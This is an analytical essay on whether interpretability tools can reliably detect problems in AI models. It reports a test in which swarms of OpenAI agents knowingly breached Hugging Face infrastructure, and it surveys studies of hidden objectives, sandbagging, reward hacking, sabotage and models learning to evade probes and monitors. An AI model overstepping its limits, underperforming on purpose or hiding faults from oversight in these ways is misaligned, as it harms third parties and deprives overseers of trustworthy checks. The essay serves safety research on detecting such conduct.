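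There is a fair case for blaming the environment. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had also failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Meta gave a similar explanation for a separate incident in which its model hacked another company during a test. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's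 latest AI model*, Meta said a "misconfiguration" had let the model reach the internet.

Unclear instructions are a less likely explanation. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly limited each agent to the specified weakness and stated that any other approach would fail. But in preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran its models with the software and standing instructions that its customers get, which encourage a model to stay within bounds, and the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

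According to Wijk and colleagues, the transcripts show that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the agents may not even have considered it cheating. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 percent joined in quickly. The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. But they thought it more likely to make the agents look better than they were, so the finding that agents knew the attack was unethical is probably sound.

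The group also did things that are difficult to attribute to any one agent. Some agents risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. One agent told itself not to do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but when another posted "GO" on the shared board with a six-minute deadline, it took this as authorisation and went ahead. Others read the same board and refused to take part. Nearly all the agents were copies of one unreleased research prototype model, so the same weights produced both attackers and refusers. The copies had different tasks and had read different things, and some of the difference in behaviour was chance.

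This is a problem for the idea of scanning a model before release. Agents were drawn into the attack by messages from other agents, which did not exist until the test was running, so testers examining a single copy would have had to imagine them. Some of the behaviour involved was visible earlier, however. When OpenAI reviewed the prototype's training, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. A detector could look for either tendency in a single copy.

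OpenAI found these trends by having other models read the agents' written reasoning, not by examining activations. It also claimed that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. OpenAI was judging its own tool in hindsight, but the agents did write down their plans remarkably openly. The incident is therefore good evidence that such problems exist, but weak evidence that interpretability is needed to find them.

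The incident reasonably counts as a model problem as well as a security failure. A leaky test environment gave the agents the opportunity, but most of them recognised the limits and crossed them anyway. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* summarised the company's own verdict as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Amodei likewise described the swarm as misaligned and warned against dismissing the incident as one company's failure. In 2025 he had called the real-world cheating seen up to then "more degenerate than it is dangerous or harmful", which was defensible at the time but no longer is.

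It is less certain how far training caused the behaviour, because only OpenAI has examined this and the independent investigation did not cover it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to investigate whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's planned remedy would work. Until someone does this, the only account of how much blame belongs to the model and how much to the environment comes from OpenAI, which is responsible for both.

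### The narrow and the broad reading

On a narrow reading, the 2027 goal covers only alignment faults, which are faults in what a model is trying to do. On a broad reading, it covers anything that developers or users would want fixed, including gaps in knowledge and ordinary mistakes. Reward hacking, backdoors and the behaviour at Hugging Face count as problems on both readings. The wrong treaty date and dangerous knowledge in a model with no tendency to misuse it count only on the broad reading.

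The narrow reading is common among safety researchers. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, responded to Amodei's essay in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. For that post, he defined safety as whether a model is "thinking misaligned thoughts" or knowingly taking high-stakes actions against people's wishes. His definition would include the Hugging Face agents, which knew they were out of bounds, and exclude honest errors. He was defining safety rather than "model problems", but he treated detecting deception as the goal.

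Goodfire, a start-up that builds interpretability tools, took a wider view in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. Its main example was an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users extravagantly and urge them to act on impulse, a problem OpenAI's tests before release had missed. Goodfire grouped this with Claude's attempts at blackmail as undesired behaviour that is hard to anticipate. Extreme flattery is still a tendency, so a generous version of the narrow reading could include it. Goodfire, in which Anthropic has invested, also has a commercial reason to want a long list of problems.

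VentureBeat went furthest, in an article written for companies that buy AI systems. It covers hallucinations, jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge, and describes a hypothetical bank using interpretability to tell a customer why it turned down a loan. Liberal.gr was in between, mentioning lying, power-seeking and "other weaknesses". Several outlets didn't address the question. Gülen and ITdaily repeated Amodei's phrase without saying what the problems were, and Tech Newsday's *Anthropic Aims to Demystify AI Black Boxes by 2027* (2025) described the plan as making models "significantly more transparent", without mentioning the detection of problems.

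The essay gives some support to both readings. The one exercise Amodei cited as progress towards finding problems used a planted alignment fault, and he wanted interpretability to be an independent check on alignment. But his list for the brain scan includes cognitive weaknesses, and he planned to sell interpretability to industries that need to explain their decisions.

The most plausible reading is probably between the two. The argument for a deadline depends on the risks of deception, power-seeking and misuse, so the goal should cover harmful tendencies, jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge. Getting dates wrong and failing to explain loan decisions are commercially important problems, but they don't need to be solved before very powerful AI arrives.

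If "model problem" includes ordinary mistakes, a method could meet the goal while missing every case of deception, because such mistakes are far more numerous than deceptive tendencies.

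## What "reliably detect most" requires

Detecting a problem means establishing that a model has it. This doesn't require finding the computations that produce the problem, changing the model to remove it, or proving that no input would ever bring it out. Anthropic could therefore meet the 2027 goal with a tool that nobody fully understands, such as a probe that separates honest answers from dishonest ones, as long as it was right often enough. Understanding the tool would still help, because otherwise it might stop working on a new model without anyone noticing.

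### Sensitivity and false alarms

A detector's accuracy depends on its sensitivity, the share of real problems it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. The 2027 goal refers only to detection, but a tool that flagged everything would have perfect sensitivity and still be useless, because it would also flag every harmless case.

Suppose that auditors suspect a model of 200 different behaviours, of which 10 are real, and that their detector has 80 percent sensitivity and a 10 percent false-positive rate. It flags 8 of the 10 real behaviours and 19 of the 190 harmless ones, so only about 30 percent of its 27 flags are correct. The 173 behaviours it clears include the 2 real ones it missed. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a suspected behaviour is real from 5 percent to about 1 percent, which is useful but well short of proof that the behaviour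 is absent.

Whether this counts as reliable depends on how much trouble false alarms cause. A team could investigate 27 suspicions before a release. But if the same detector ran on a million conversations, of which 100 were deceptive, it would flag 80 of the deceptive ones and nearly 100,000 of the others.

Researchers often test detectors on balanced sets, in which half the examples are real problems, and this makes it easy to forget how rare real problems are. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) used balanced sets to test probes that detect spam and dishonesty after training on very few examples of either. On a balanced set of 200 behaviours, the detector above would flag 80 of the 100 real problems and 10 of the other behaviours, so 89 percent of its alarms would be genuine. Balanced sets are a sensible way to compare probes, but they give little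 indication of how many false alarms auditors will face.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from conditions closer to real use. The team, at Goodfire, built probes that flag invented facts in long answers by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. On examples held back for validation, the main probe had an AUC of 0.94, where AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen problem case above a randomly chosen harmless one. When the team ran the whole system on text as the model wrote it, 85 percent of the flags were right, but the system caught only 56 percent of the invented claims. That is literally "most", but few people would call it reliable. However, the team had not tuned the threshold for raising a flag, and a lower one would have caught more inventions while raising more false alarms.

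However, the 56 percent is a share of individual claims, whereas the 2027 goal is about problems. A model that invents facts does so repeatedly. If the probe's misses are independent, it has a better than 99.9 percent chance of catching at least one of ten invented facts. Auditors would still have to check that the probe fires more often than it does on a sound model, since false alarms also accumulate over many outputs. But a detector that is mediocre on single outputs can be very good at establishing that a model has a fault, provided the fault shows up often. If a model deceives people only once, at the moment when it matters, the detector has only one chance to catch it.

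### Most of an unknown total

To say that a tool detects most problems, Anthropic would have to know roughly how many there are. Suppose that auditors know of 20 problems in a model and their tool detects 16 of them, which is 80 percent. If the model has another 30 that no one has found, the true figure is 16 out of 50, or 32 percent. The auditors could not tell from the audit whether those other problems exist.

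Researchers can partly get around this in two ways. They can plant problems in a model, so that they know the total, but this tests the detector only on faults that people thought of. They can also wait until a model has been in use for a year, list the faults that came to light, and check how many the detector had flagged, but this is slow and counts only the faults somebody noticed.

Ecologists face a similar difficulty when they estimate the number of fish in a lake, and they solve it by comparing two catches. If interpretability finds 20 problems, testing from the outside finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then outside testing found half of what interpretability found. Perhaps it finds half of all problems, which would put the total at about 30. The two methods together have found 25, so about 5 would remain. This estimate assumes that a problem missed by one method is no more likely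 to be missed by the other. A model that is good at deceiving its developers might hide the same problems from both, which would make the estimate too low.

The count also depends on how people divide up problems, since a tendency to flatter users could count as one problem or as a separate problem for each subject where it comes up.

Weighting problems by severity can change which tools detect "most" of them. Suppose a model has nine minor faults and one that would lead it to sabotage its developers' work. A tool that finds only the minor faults scores 90 percent by count, while a tool that finds only the sabotage scores 10 percent. If the sabotage counts for as much as 100 minor faults, the scores become 8 percent and 92 percent. People could easily disagree about the weight by a factor of ten, but even a weight of 10 would leave the second tool slightly ahead. Amodei's argument for a deadline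 rests on the dangers of very powerful AI, which favours weighting by severity. But "most" ordinarily refers to a plain count, which also avoids the need to agree on weights.

### How many tests would be enough

Assume for the moment that researchers have settled what to count. They test the detector on *n* real problems and it finds all of them. If its true sensitivity is *p*, the chance of this happening is

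$$p^n.$$

When that chance is below 5 percent, researchers can reject the value *p* at 95 percent confidence. A detector that finds exactly half of all problems would get five out of five only 3.1 percent of the time, so five detections without a miss are enough to support "more than half". Four are not, because the chance is then 6.3 percent. Higher claims need many more tests, and a single miss raises the number further:

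| Claim about sensitivity | Tests needed with no miss | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 percent | 5 | 8 |
| At least 80 percent | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90 percent | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95 percent | 59 | 93 |

A few test cases can support the literal claim that a method detects "most" problems, but "reliably" requires many more. If "reliably" means detecting at least 95 percent of problems, Anthropic would need 59 successes in a row. Likewise, 59 harmless cases without a false alarm would support a false-positive rate of no more than 5 percent.

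These numbers hold only if the tests are independent and representative. If five teams all find the same fault in the same model, they have shown that this fault can be found, but they have sampled only one fault and can't claim that the method would find most others. Representativeness is harder to achieve, because testers can draw only on problems that they have seen or imagined. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay giving one Anthropic researcher's personal view, makes this point about an exercise in which researchers who know every test try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If they succeed, the tests need improving, but if they fail, that is "only indirect and contingent positive evidence for safety", because the space of possible misaligned models is large.

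### Interpretability as the test set

Machine learning developers normally reserve some data for testing the finished system, because a system's score on its training data overstates how well it performs. Amodei applied this idea to alignment in a footnote to the 2025 essay. The methods that shape a model's behaviour, such as training on human feedback, would be the training set, and interpretability would be the test set. He therefore warned against training on interpretability results or checking them frequently.

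He thought repeated consultation does damage much more slowly than direct training. A scan that returns only pass or fail gives developers at most one bit of information. A probe inside the training loop scores every output the model produces, and training can adjust the model in response each time.

Even the slow route can fail quickly. Suppose a detector misses a certain fault 10 percent of the time, and developers retrain the model whenever the detector finds it but never remove the fault. The chance that the detector catches the fault in all of 20 attempts is 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12 percent. So there is an 88 percent chance that at least one faulty version passes, and developers who stop at the first pass will release it. With five attempts, the chance of a faulty version passing is 41 percent. If the detector missed the fault only 1 percent of the time, the chance over 20 attempts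 would be 18 percent.

This fits awkwardly with Amodei's comparison to a doctor who keeps rescanning a patient, although he attached the footnote to that sentence. Repeated scans are mostly harmless in medicine because nobody chooses a drug for its ability to make the next scan look clean. Developers who keep changing a model until its scan is clean are doing something close to choosing changes that way, even if unintentionally.

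This approach can still work if developers use a scan that shows a fault to find and fix its cause, which should take few repetitions. *Putting up Bumpers* proposes roughly this. Developers audit a model at several points in training, using many methods in parallel. When they see a warning sign, they look for its cause in the training data and logs, go back to an earlier version, change the training and try again. The essay's example is Claude 3.7, which showed signs of reward hacking in coding tasks when it was partly trained. Adjustments to its training reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

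The Anthropic essay acknowledges that each round selects a little for models that can get past the tests. It says that with excellent versions of all the proposed tests, developers could plausibly go through the loop "thousands of times" without much harm, but with two or three tests even a handful of rounds could fail. For example, if each test misses a fault 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, six tests will all miss it once in a million attempts. The chance of this happening in a thousand retries is about 0.1 percent. With two tests, the chance reaches 18 percent after 20 retries.

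The benefit of using six methods depends mostly on their independence, and six that share a blind spot detect little more than one would. More tests also mean more false alarms. If each of the six independently has a 10 percent false-positive rate, 47 percent of sound models will set off at least one, and developers will retrain some models unnecessarily. The post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* argues, by analogy with natural selection, that each round of retraining removes the bad behaviours the tools can detect, further training for ability creates new ones, and over many generations bad behaviours evolve to evade the tools.

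### The dispute over training on interpretability

Some researchers want to go beyond occasional scans and train models directly on the output of interpretability tools. Opponents call this "the most forbidden technique", a phrase that *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) traces to Mowshowitz. They share Amodei's worry that such training only teaches a model to hide its faults from the tools.

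*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters against probes for harmfulness or dishonesty. When the probes stayed fixed, the models quickly learned to shift their activations to the harmless side of the probes' boundary while the unwanted behaviour continued. When the researchers kept updating the probes as the models changed, the models became much less willing to help with harmful requests and more resistant to jailbreaks, and the one trained for honesty lied less under pressure. Afterwards, newly trained probes could detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as in the original models.

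The harmfulness result looks less clear-cut because the retrained models rarely refused dangerous requests and often treated them as harmless. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The answer is safe, but it is hard to tell whether the model had become more careful or had learned to produce text that the probes would score as harmless. Also, a new probe's success on labelled examples of known faults doesn't show that it would catch a fault nobody has labelled, which is what a test set is meant to check.

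Prasad and colleagues used a gentler method. Their probes scored the model's attempts to correct or withdraw its own invented claims, and the scores formed part of the training reward. They ran these probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't raise its score by changing its own activations. The full system cut invented claims by 58 percent. The model's inventing less in the first place accounted for 10 points of that, and corrections prompted by the probes during writing accounted for 48. The scoring cost about $3,800 for most of the training run, against an estimated $344,000 for a large commercial model with web search. The probes still worked on the trained model. The main weakness is that the same commercial model provided the labels for the probes and graded the final results, although the team also checked labels by hand.

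Both experiments trained fairly small models for a known behaviour, and neither tested whether a method that looks for unknown problems would still work afterwards. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that evading the probe might become easier for a model than learning the behaviour with more optimisation.

A model seems less likely to learn to get past a probe when it has an easy honest alternative. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by a Google DeepMind researcher, argues that training favours whatever is easiest to learn, so an intervention needs to be only a little harder to break than the good behaviour is to learn. Models can easily learn to admit that they don't know something, for example. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review from July 2026, describes the opposite case, where researchers rewarded models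 for exactly the behaviour that a probe was meant to detect, and the models learned to get past it.

The post also defends training on a model's internals more generally. It argues that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that there is no reason in principle to train on outputs but not internals. Some things may be easier to specify using internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew that someone was watching. The post also doubts that there is much of a test set to protect. It says "We don't have lie detectors that I trust" and describes the use of interpretability in Anthropic's reports on new models as experimental.

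A commenter on the post gave what I think most opponents would regard as the central reply.

 

If developers train only on a model's behaviour, they can still check its written reasoning and then its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad signs disappear, the model may have hidden them, and developers have nothing deeper to check. The post's author answered that "internals" covers many methods, and that when training breaks one kind of probe, another may still work.

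The two sides disagree less than the nickname suggests. The July 2026 review proposes that developers may train on any measure, provided they hold back others that don't share its weaknesses. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* responds to Amodei's footnote with a similar split, using lightweight interpretability tools during training and slower, more thorough ones for the final test. Goodfire admits that all such solutions are hypothetical so far, and that the most successful tools rest on a shared assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. Goodfire has a commercial stake, since it is testing a platform for training models this way.

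The Google DeepMind researcher was most worried about probes that developers keep retraining, expecting them to work better but to leave models that nobody can probe. The September 2026 experiments confirmed that retrained probes work better but, at least in small models, did not confirm that they make models impossible to probe.

A detector can become unreliable even if it is never used in training. The July 2026 review describes an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, with no penalty from any probe. General-purpose deception probes fell from an AUC of about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A new probe trained on examples from those same tasks detected the cheating perfectly, so the information was still in the model. Anyone claiming reliable detection would therefore have to measure sensitivity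 again on each new model, and perhaps at several stages of its training.

### Detecting alone or adding to other tests

Read literally, the 2027 goal requires interpretability itself to detect most problems. Amodei's wider argument suggests a different standard, because he valued interpretability as an independent check, and such a check is useful mainly for catching problems that other checks miss.

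Suppose a model has 10 serious problems and outside tests find 6. One interpretability tool finds 7, including all 6 of those, so it detects most problems but adds only one that the tests missed. Another tool finds only 3, all of which the outside tests missed. It falls far short of detecting most problems, but it raises the total found from 6 to 9, and those 3 probably include the ones a deceptive model would hide.

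Some methods don't fit either category. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives the example of steering a model so that it does not think it is being tested, as Anthropic did with a test model. The model's behaviour then reveals the problem. Interpretability arguably deserves some credit if the problem would otherwise have stayed hidden, although on a strict reading it has only improved an outside test and has detected nothing itself.

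Both standards are reasonable, but they need different evidence. Researchers can show that interpretability detects problems on its own by counting what it finds. To show what it adds, they need to compare investigators who can look inside a model with equally skilled investigators who have the same amount of time but can see only its inputs and outputs.

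## Tests on models with deliberately planted problems

Researchers use auditing games to measure detection against a known number of faults. They train a fault into a model, give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is, and count how often the investigators identify it. The total number of faults is still slightly uncertain, because the original model already has quirks, and an investigator may report one of those instead of the planted fault.

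### The experiment behind the 2025 essay

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the exercise that Amodei cited as progress. The planted fault was more elaborate than the loophole-seeking that Amodei gave as an example. It involved reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models can have unintended biases, such as giving higher scores to answers that mention chocolate. The red team wanted a chatbot that knowingly exploited such biases and kept quiet about it.

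*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the red team planted a problem in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, which supposedly catalogued 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were not, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The red team then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences when it answered users, and to conceal that it was doing so. They used the other five to check whether the model had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models or just 47 separate habits.

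Four teams of people investigated the finished model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them detected the hidden objective. Amodei said that some of the teams had used interpretability tools, but that doesn't establish that any team needed them.

Three out of four sounds like "most", but it is very little data. If every team had the same chance *p* of finding the fault, the chance of at least three successes would be

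$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4,$$

which is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.25. At 95 percent confidence, then, the result rules out only success rates below about 25 percent.

Even that figure depends on counting the four teams as independent trials, although they all examined the same fault. The sample size for estimating the share of faults that such teams would find is therefore one. A method that finds only one fault in twenty would still pass a single test 5 percent of the time, so the lower bound on that share is 5 percent.

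### What the sparse autoencoders added

The sparse autoencoder in this experiment had an advantage because its training data included the invented documents about biased reward models, so it could learn a feature for them. When Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, the agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the documents but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raised the worry that sparse autoencoders may essentially be a complicated way of searching for incriminating training data.

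A developer auditing its own model has the training data, so using it is fair. But the developer can also search the data directly, which is simpler.

Questioning the model also worked to some extent. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message, 1.2 percent of the samples revealed something about reward-model biases. When they had it continue a third-person text about the assistant, 11.4 percent did. At that rate, 20 samples would have about a 91 percent chance of including at least one revealing sample, but an investigator would have to recognise it among 19 or so plausible but wrong explanations.

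In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it to resist questioning by an automated interrogator. Both tricks then produced almost no confessions. The team also tried an off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder that had never processed the invented documents. One of its features became active when the model exploited a bias, for example by quoting a country's population in brackets or adding needless decimal places. The feature also became active when the model read the documents about the Oxford study. It is encouraging that a single feature connected habits that look unrelated. However, the feature normally responds to chemistry and other technical text, so an investigator who did not know the answer might well have ignored it. The team was unsure whether finding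 it would have helped anyone win the auditing game.

### Agents in place of human teams

People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. They also differ in skill, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) calls it "near-impossible" to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. AI agents can replay the same game as often as researchers like, with no memory of earlier attempts.

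Anthropic's investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game that Marks and colleagues had designed in 13 percent of runs. The agent tended to stick with its first idea, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had an outer process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. The company found that interpretability and data search were both key to its success. It also acknowledged that it had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on other models.

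A different agent held hundreds of probing conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. If the ten were a random sample of faults, the 95 percent lower bound on the detection rate would be about 39 percent. That supports "most" better than the human game did, but it is still below half. The agent relied on conversation rather than activations, and a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A commenter on the post noted that the agents had missed the more dangerous faults, which were deliberately poor work on research and cheating on coding tests. With ten behaviours that may be chance, but it is a concern if problems are weighted by severity.

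### A larger benchmark

The most informative comparison so far is AuditBench, which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released in February 2026. Most of them worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme. They made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, invented citations, and praise reserved for Anthropic researchers. They trained half of the models on example conversations that displayed the behaviour and the other half on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, the stronger of which also penalised confessions.

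The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in each set-up it had at most one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. Some of the overall results were:

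| Extra tool | Type | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, with many openings written by a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, with many prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Target answers from a forced first phrase, with many phrases from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
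| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools were ways of prompting the model, and they depended on the helper model. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it.

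On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made little difference on the models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points, because a tool that yields nothing useful still takes up the agent's time. Steering towards honesty was particularly harmful because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

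Sparse autoencoders helped most with a model that expressed scepticism of AI regulation whenever a user asked about specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features for AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, a newer white-box method, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised only Anthropic researchers. Having that model write the user's messages revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to the behaviour.

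Sheshadri and colleagues distinguish the information a tool provides from what the agent does with it. For a model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might have understood the clue, so the AuditBench scores partly measure Claude Haiku 4.5's skill as an investigator. The team expects better agents to narrow the gap. Better agents seem unlikely to help only the white-box tools, though, since they would also write better prompts.

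The highest score, 58 percent, counts as "most", but it comes from a black-box tool and is an average over runs. It also doesn't account for false alarms, because all 56 models have a planted fault and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

### Putting activations into words

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features that the investigator must interpret. Since late 2025 researchers have put much of their effort into methods that describe activations in ordinary sentences instead. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples. These were questions about the instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before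 or after the point where the activations came from.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models that kept secrets. Twenty of these models had learned to give hints about a word without ever saying it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden instructions without admitting it, the oracle succeeded 59 percent of the time and the best earlier method 52 percent. The strongest black-box method was to have the model finish a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracles at least matched this method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks and did worse on the third.

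An oracle learns from questions whose answers researchers already know, which limits what they can teach it. Natural language autoencoders, the method Anthropic now highlights, avoid the need for answers. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a short text. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild *h* from the text alone. Training adjusts both to make the average of

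$$\|h - \mathrm{reconstructor}(\mathrm{verbaliser}(h))\|^2$$

as small as possible, on the theory that a text from which one can rebuild the activation must contain most of its information. In practice the texts preserved 60 to 80 percent of the variation. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true or even readable. It reads like prose because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the training from summaries written by Claude.

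Researchers tested natural language autoencoders on the model that pandered to reward models. Agents using one identified the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably done. Typically, an agent asked the model for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found that the autoencoder's description of the model's activations mentioned known biases of reward models. The worry about sparse autoencoders does not apply here, because the natural language autoencoder's training texts did not include the invented documents. Ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic texts did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the reward model biases behind it.

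This is the best result for interpretability in any auditing game so far, but it has limits. The team read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained the autoencoder on a layer two-thirds of the way through, its texts mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose. The method also mainly helped agents connect the odd habits they had already found, and did little to uncover more. Agents that could search only the data from the first training stage, which contained the invented documents, did well without interpretability. They did better than agents with all the training data, which looked mostly in the later stages and missed the evidence.

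The planted fault also suits this method unusually well, because the model had read thousands of words of invented research about its own fault, including a name and a university. A model that picked up a bad habit by accident would not have a ready-made description for the verbaliser to repeat.

Researchers have since raised several doubts about whether the texts describe what they appear to describe:

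- The verbaliser may reconstruct the passage the model was reading and then guess from that, like any reader. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. 
- The verbaliser is a full language model, so it can infer things that the activation does not contain, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out.
- A text can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which the texts picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

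The Taboo models offer a partial answer to the first doubt, because the secret word never appears in the text. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers applied verbalisers made for four original models, unchanged, to 12 altered copies that were hiding a word. The verbalisers named the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. An auditor who reads many positions would probably notice the word, though a verbaliser might sometimes guess it from the model's hints.

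The newest tests are less favourable. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge such things as the native language of an essay's author. It did better when it had the autoencoder's texts than when it read the essay, which suggests that the method extracts knowledge the model has but can't report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the essays alone. Every test score improved over the first 100 of 500 training steps, but some then declined while the reconstruction continued to improve.

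Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the texts reveal why a model gave a wrong answer, in particular whether a misleading hint had caused it. None of their improvements to the method helped with this. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others which found that several methods based on activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. If that holds generally, activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, which would seriously limit their use for detecting a model's tendencies.

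### Games that include innocent models

To measure how often a method wrongly flags models with no planted problem, researchers have to include such models in the test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than the model can, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

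The red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed, on some tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three did not, but two of them had distracting behaviors such as switching languages or using many double negatives. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes for deception. To win, it had to assign at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging to each model that sandbagged and no more than 50 percent to each of the others.

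The team judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three models that were not sandbagging and one of the two that were, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagger. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on a few correct answers. It then identified Cedar as a sandbagger and correctly cleared one of the three models that were not, but it withdrew its suspicion of the other sandbagger, so it judged two of the five correctly.

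The probes did better than the transcripts. They correctly signalled deception in one of the sandbaggers on many tasks, and the blue team would have done somewhat better by following them. But the probes also reacted to the double negatives, and the team had no good way to check their signals, so it mostly set them aside. After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers also got promising signals from sparse autoencoders, but they did not claim that these would have let the blue team win.

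The most useful technique was training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test, which restored its full performance every time. The training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. This may not matter to a developer that only wants accurate test scores, because it can apply the training to every model without working out which ones are sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues declined to estimate a detection rate because they had only ten models, including those in an easier trial game, and a single blue team.

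A later Anthropic test went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human investigator used an automated auditing agent to examine three models that would try to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The investigator identified all three saboteurs and accused neither harmless model. Finding all three supports a detection rate above about 37 percent. The main difference from the British game is that nobody had trained these saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, so the test covers the easier part of the problem.

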